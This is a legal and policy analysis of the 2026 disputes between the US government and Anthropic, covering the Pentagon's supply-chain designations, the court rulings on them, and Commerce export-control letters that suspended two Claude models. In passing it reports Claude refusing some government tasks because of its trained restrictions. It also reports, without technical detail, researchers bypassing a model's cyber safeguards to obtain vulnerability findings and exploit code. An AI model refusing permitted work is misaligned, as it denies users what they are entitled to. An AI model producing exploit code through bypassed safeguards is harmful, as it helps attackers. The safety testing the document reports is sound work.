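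Friedler and Selbst argue that the OMB memoranda have gained democratic legitimacy from public input and from surviving a change of party in the White House. That fairly defends the testing requirements, which Congress had asked for, but it doesn't justify everything a president can put in a contract. For example, in the same order that ended Johnson's affirmative action duties, Trump told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs and to treat the certification as material under the False Claims Act.

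## 2026: the Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic and its supply-chain designations

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagreed about what the military could use Claude for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. He then designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds. Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the designations. No court has ruled on the threat, because the government never carried it out.

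### Two exclusions and a deadline

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

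That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to comply, according to Rozenshtein.

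The Pentagon argued that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Commanders do not want to find out during a battle that a supplier thinks they have broken its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case in this way. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he thinks a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. (Thayer filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.)

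Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

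Both positions are defensible. Congress has not passed substantive rules for military AI, so "any lawful use" leaves most of the choices to the Pentagon, while usage limits leave some of them to an unelected company. Rozenshtein wants Congress to make the rules and thinks the dispute would never have arisen if it had done so.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the limits. He said that if it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

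### What Title I could compel

Hegseth was probably referring to Title I, which Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analyzed the day after the meeting. Title I lets the government prioritize contracts, require companies to accept them, and allocate resources. How far these powers reach depends on what the government demands.

A priority order would have been enough if the Pentagon had wanted only faster access, but slow service was not its complaint. Such an order would have required Anthropic to process the military's requests before those of other customers. Rozenshtein considers this use well established because the government already places priority orders for software and IT services. Officials would have needed to compel a new contract only if Anthropic had let the old one end. They might also have used the allocation power to reserve part of the company's computing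 capacity.

The Pentagon wanted the same model without the two usage limits. A priority order is poorly suited to that demand because it changes when a company delivers, but not obviously the terms on which it sells. Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have tried both grounds. Its policy for the military had always contained the two exclusions, so they look like established terms, even though it had negotiated other terms. But a company loses this protection if the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and the Commerce Secretary works for the same President as Hegseth.

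If the government compelled acceptance, the two sides would argue over whether Claude without usage limits is a different product. The government could say that the model and its weights stay the same and only the contract changes. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 memorandum on the Act and frontier AI, told Rozenshtein that neither argument was "a slam dunk".

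The allocation power probably gives the government its best argument, because the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording favors the government. A judge might still hesitate, because allocation has historically meant dividing a limited supply, whereas here the government would be rewriting one customer's contract for a model that customer already has. The judge could read "conditions" to mean only conditions on how a supply is shared. But the Act does not require a finding of scarcity for every allocation, and Congress left the choice of conditions to the President.

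Even without the contract terms, Claude might have refused some of the Pentagon's tasks, because Anthropic also trains it to follow certain principles. Officials could then have demanded a retrained model. A priority order would not help, since Anthropic would have no such model to deliver sooner, and a model that does not exist is hard to allocate. The government would have to rely on compelled acceptance and show that this power covers things a company does not make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act that way, but Baker argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. By default, though, the Commerce regulation lets a company refuse such an order.

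A retraining order would also depend on Anthropic's engineers being willing to do the work. Title I does not apply to employment contracts, so the President could order Anthropic to build a model but could not order its engineers to stay.

The closest precedent Rozenshtein found is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York denied the government's request in one of those cases. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in the courts' powers but doesn't specifically authorize the government to make a company produce anything. The Defense Production Act does, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices and that a retraining order would therefore compel speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that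 some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

### The tariff ruling and the power of a threat

The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs days before Hegseth made his threat. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine and expects it to count against ambitious readings of Title I. But the part of the opinion that relied on the doctrine did not have a majority. The six justices who ruled against the tariffs agreed only that the power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include the power to impose tariffs.

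That holding does limited damage to the Pentagon's case, because Congress expressly gave the President power to make companies accept and perform contracts, so the government would not have to infer that power from a vague verb. An order to retrain a model would be easier to challenge. Judges who accept the major questions doctrine could ask for clearer words from Congress, while others could ask whether performing a contract ordinarily includes inventing a new product. The doctrine's supporters would also have to explain why an order to one company about one product is a major question. They could answer that the same reading of the statute would let a president order the redesign of any AI model in the country.

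Hegseth's threat could work even if he lost this argument. Baker observed that officials can sometimes get what they want just because they might have a power. A company that disobeys a Title I order risks criminal penalties, so Bullock expected that Anthropic, if it received one, would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within days, but a court usually has nothing to review until the government issues an order. Until then, the company has to decide whether to give in without knowing what the law allows, and it has more to lose from a wrong guess than the officials do.

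Before the threat, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The threat therefore could not have caused those agreements, which left Anthropic isolated. Anthropic still refused, and the government never issued the order, so the questions about usage limits and retraining remain untested.

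The threat changed the significance of Biden's reporting requirement. As Rozenshtein points out, that use of Title VII makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Defense Production Act does not cover AI at all. But it does little to justify an order under Title I, because the power to ask how a company tests a model does not include the power to decide how customers may use it. The precedent probably mattered more politically. Republicans had called Biden's questionnaires overreach, and two years later a Republican administration was threatening something far more coercive under the same Act. The pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would modestly limit Title I.

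### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In a March order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that this ban would disqualify a defense contractor for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

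The paperwork came afterward. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the determination the next day, and on March 4 Anthropic received two letters, each invoking a different statute. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael's memorandum argued for treating Anthropic as a threat because the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a say in operational decisions, questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a fight, or that the model might contain biases the Pentagon could not detect.

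Both statutes required the Secretary to find in writing that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the statutes differ in ways that turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
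| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, data extraction, or other manipulation |
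| Notice to the supplier | Not part of the standard procedure | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. According to Lin's March order, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Neither statute authorizes a President to ban a supplier from the whole government by social media post, or a Secretary to stop contractors from doing private business with that supplier.

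Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The one in San Francisco challenged the section 3252 designation and the two posts, and the one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the section 4713 designation.

### The first orders, March to June

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the posts and the section 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing channels on April 3.

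The litigation also made the government clarify how far the designation reached. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that Justice Department lawyers told the court defense contractors could use Claude for commercial work or for other federal agencies. Contractors could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. By then, Hegseth's post had already led more than a hundred customers to contact Anthropic with worries, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

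The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They found little precedent on the question, accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and expedited the case.

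At the May 19 argument, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that Anthropic then filed a second petition so that its challenge would also cover the new decision. The court combined the two petitions.

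### The California ruling of August 27

Lin's final ruling, which covered section 3252, the two posts and agencies' responses to them, favored Anthropic on nearly everything. She read section 3252 as covering an adversary who secretly tampers with a system, not an American company that openly insists on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work but had not shown that anyone had considered one. His letters to congressional committees lacked the explanation the statute requires. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was still negotiating with the company.

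The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. A week later Michael wrote only that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

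Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael's memorandum was unusually direct evidence of this, because it treated the company's statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk. Lin also counted the government's conduct before and after the designation against it, citing Michael's friendly email and the White House's April talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

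Lin also thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted his claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The argument is persuasive about sabotage, because a company forced to supply a model would have more reason to tamper with it. It is less persuasive against the Pentagon's complaint about usage limits, because a Title I order might have removed those limits.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had acted without any power, because it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. It also lost some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or done nothing. Lin decided that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction, but that the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

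### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation over a dissent by Judge Karen Henderson. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

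The statutory dispute was about the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The majority read "deny" the use of a product to mean only declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk.

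The text of section 4713 partly supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" rather than "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually interpret a general phrase in that position in light of the items before it. The practical consequences favor Henderson's reading. Software companies routinely restrict what customers may do with their products, and the majority's definition could cover any that sells to the government. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but courts defer heavily to such findings about national security. CCIA, which had joined a brief for Anthropic, warns that the ruling gives the Pentagon a way to coerce its suppliers.

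The two statutes are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each one means. Their views of the facts and the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the government's actions. She was also reviewing the two posts, which were openly hostile to the company, but Hegseth had signed both designations on the same day.

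The courts also saw the model's restrictions differently. The refusals Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. Katsas gave more weight to the training that shapes every version of the model. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing how that training will affect a model in combat, but it could investigate this through testing, and the same question arises with any developer's models.

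On due process, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling on Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Katsas held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward were enough. In urgent cases, Section 4713 lets the government act before the company can respond. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, so it is hard to see why this case was urgent. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued.

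The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and contractors can still use Claude in their private work. The Pentagon lost one case but can still exclude the company because it invoked two statutes with separate routes to court.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and had excused him from giving the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that he expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018,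 though three cases are too few to support a strong forecast. If the full court declines, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to decide whether a supplier's open refusal of a contract term can make it a supply-chain risk.

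## January 2024 to November 2026: export controls on computing, model weights and model access

While two courts were considering the Pentagon's designations, the Commerce Department used a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, against Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a license before any foreign national could have access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off that night for all customers worldwide. The government had previously applied the act to AI almost entirely by controlling chips.

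### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act's licensing requirements through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover "dual-use" items, civilian products that also have military uses. The regulations still apply to an item after it has gone abroad. They can require another license to send it on to a third country (a reexport) or to change its user or purpose within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer).

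The Act has no sunset clause. After the previous statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the regulations in force for 17 years by renewing a declared emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). BIS's power over exports therefore no longer depends on periodic renewal, unlike its power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act.

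BIS keeps a public control list with numbered entries. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, falls under entry 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the entry and the destination. BIS also has end-use rules, which can apply to items that are not on the list. A company needs a license to export an ordinary product if it knows the buyer will use the product in a missile program, or that the product will go to the military intelligence service of certain countries.

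Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. A laboratory that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas may need the same license as one that sends them to Shanghai.

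BIS usually changes these requirements by publishing a rule. When it wants to act faster or more quietly, it sends an "is-informed" letter to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters dealt with particular customers, and public restrictions often followed. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received one in 2025.

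A company has good reasons to obey such a letter immediately. A willful violation of the 2018 Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, far more than the penalty for refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but it generally can't challenge a decision as arbitrary.

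### From cloud customers to model weights

A Chinese company that export controls bar from buying advanced chips can still rent time on them over the internet, because BIS did not consider the sale of cloud computing an export.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA, instead of export control law, to learn more about this trade. The rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must, and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreign customers or in particular countries.

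IEEPA gives the President broad powers over transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so the department did not have to show that renting a computer was an export. It still needed to connect the rule to a declared national emergency, and it used one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The proposal combined Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers with the instructions on AI training in Biden's 2023 order, and it was still unfinished when Trump returned to office.

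In January 2025, the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to model weights through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips. It created a worldwide licensing system that placed few restrictions on close allies and capped how much computing power most other countries could import. It also added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement, unless the developers had published them.

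Controlling model weights fitted export control law fairly well, because weights are a file and sending that file abroad resembles sending a blueprint. The entry did not restrict foreigners from using a model whose weights stayed on the developer's servers.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. It promised a replacement and a formal notice of rescission.

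Neither came for a long time. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026 because only another rule could remove it, although BIS had announced that it would not enforce it. The pause also caused confusion about older controls. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that companies still needed a license, required since 2023, to sell advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

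In early June 2026, the Trump administration had no working control on model weights and had never controlled access to models. It had called the Biden administration's attempt bad for the industry.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

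Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreign nationals in the United States, even those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

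Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its older models stayed available. The company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship information, presumably so that it could comply with such an order while blocking fewer users.

The government was concerned about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. An export control is an odd remedy for that, because a criminal in Ohio could exploit the weakness as easily as one abroad, and the letter's terms would not have stopped him. The letter protected Americans from domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. The law suited officials' purpose if they mainly wanted to stop foreign intelligence services. If they wanted a recall, the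 letter had that effect, although the statute does not provide for recalls.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the weakness

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes what each side said next.

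David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the problem, which could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they sent the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused because it preferred to keep its product on sale. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the finding. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency were also worried.

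Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same evening. The company said that the weakness was narrow and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had warned at the launch that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

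Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including a Chinese model and one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

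Anthropic's account is easier to check because it names the models it tested, whereas the government has not published its evidence. The comparison with weaker models matters most, because it is evidence of how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, since it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that would hurt Anthropic. The officials may also have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one, which a test of the first bypass could not rule out.

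The two versions also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem, which matters for legitimacy regardless of the technical facts. Sacks said Anthropic had refused a request to fix it. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the concern, even when the letter arrived. Both could be true if officials asked the company to act without showing it the evidence.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because of the supply-chain designations. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. Some observers therefore saw the letter as further punishment, although Amazon's involvement and how quickly the two sides settled give reason to doubt this.

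### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Meanwhile, more than a hundred cybersecurity researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering defensive work.

On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the government first allowed the return of Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to users it had chosen.

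Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and announced the decision on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to customers on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to have been the only reason for lifting the controls.

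According to Baran, Lutnick based his June 30 letter partly on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company failed to keep those commitments or if circumstances changed.

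Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly tell the government about significant bypasses of the safeguards and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would also assign staff and computing power to joint research and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued testing that the company had done with the government for nearly two years.

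These commitments cover much more than the export of two models. No statute required Anthropic to give the government its future models before release, and Lutnick could not have ordered it to do so under export control law, but he could make the return of a commercially vital product depend on a promise to do so. Anthropic may have been willing to make most of these commitments anyway, since it had called for more government testing. But a competitor reading about the episode cannot tell which commitments were voluntary and which were conditions for getting the models back.

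### Whether the law covered access to a model

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented application of export control laws to the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, more so than the Pentagon's designation under section 3252. Bloomberg later published the text, which allowed lawyers to examine the authorities Lutnick had cited.

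50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress expected some new technologies to matter before BIS could add them to its list, so it allowed interim controls and gave the example of telling a person that a license is required. An is-informed letter about a frontier model therefore resembles what Congress described.

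But the section applies only to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. BIS does not seem to have completed that process for either model, as both were three days old. The government could cite BIS's November 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, which included AI. But that list named whole fields of research, and requesting comments on them did not amount to identifying them under the section.

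**15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, an end-use rule, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item covered by the regulations, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can do this without a public process. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk.

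Yet Lutnick required a license for every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for basing such a requirement on a rule about named countries. The government might answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada under a false name, so a control limited to China would be useless for an online service. This is a serious argument for checking customers carefully, but a less convincing one for requiring a license for a Canadian law office, because the same reasoning would justify making every country-specific rule about an online product worldwide.

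**Whether a model is a controlled item.** Both provisions require something to export. The regulations cover "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown observes that the letter did not say which items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were required for, and that the government had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

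Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit. But the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used Fable 5, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees who worked with them. Some of those employees might have been best able to repair the safeguards.

One legal question is whether answering a prompt is an export or a "release". When a customer in Toronto types a question, the answer crosses the border but the model does not. When a foreign national in New York does the same, nothing crosses a border, so the government must rely on the deemed-export rule and show that Anthropic released technology or source code to that person.

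Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it did not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer, but no weights, source code or description of the model's design.

The government's best reply would be based on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of the model, then the answers reveal something about the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write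 and read, but not object code, which computers run. A skilled person can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, but BIS does not treat access to object code as a release.

The analogy is strong, but it may support a broader conclusion than the essay's argument requires. Weights are also run by computers and barely readable by people. A court that saw them as closer to object code than to a blueprint might decide that even an employee who handles them has not received a deemed export.

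Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which individual answers could be controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a piece of controlled hacking software, the explanation may be information required to develop that software, and the user has received it. This theory would support controlling particular kinds of answers. To justify cutting off all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter put the license requirement on the models and did not mention answers.

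**BIS's own opinions on cloud computing.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. They are not regulations, and BIS can change its position. But after *Loper Bright* they are a bigger problem for the government, because the letter contradicted BIS's consistent interpretation without explaining the change.

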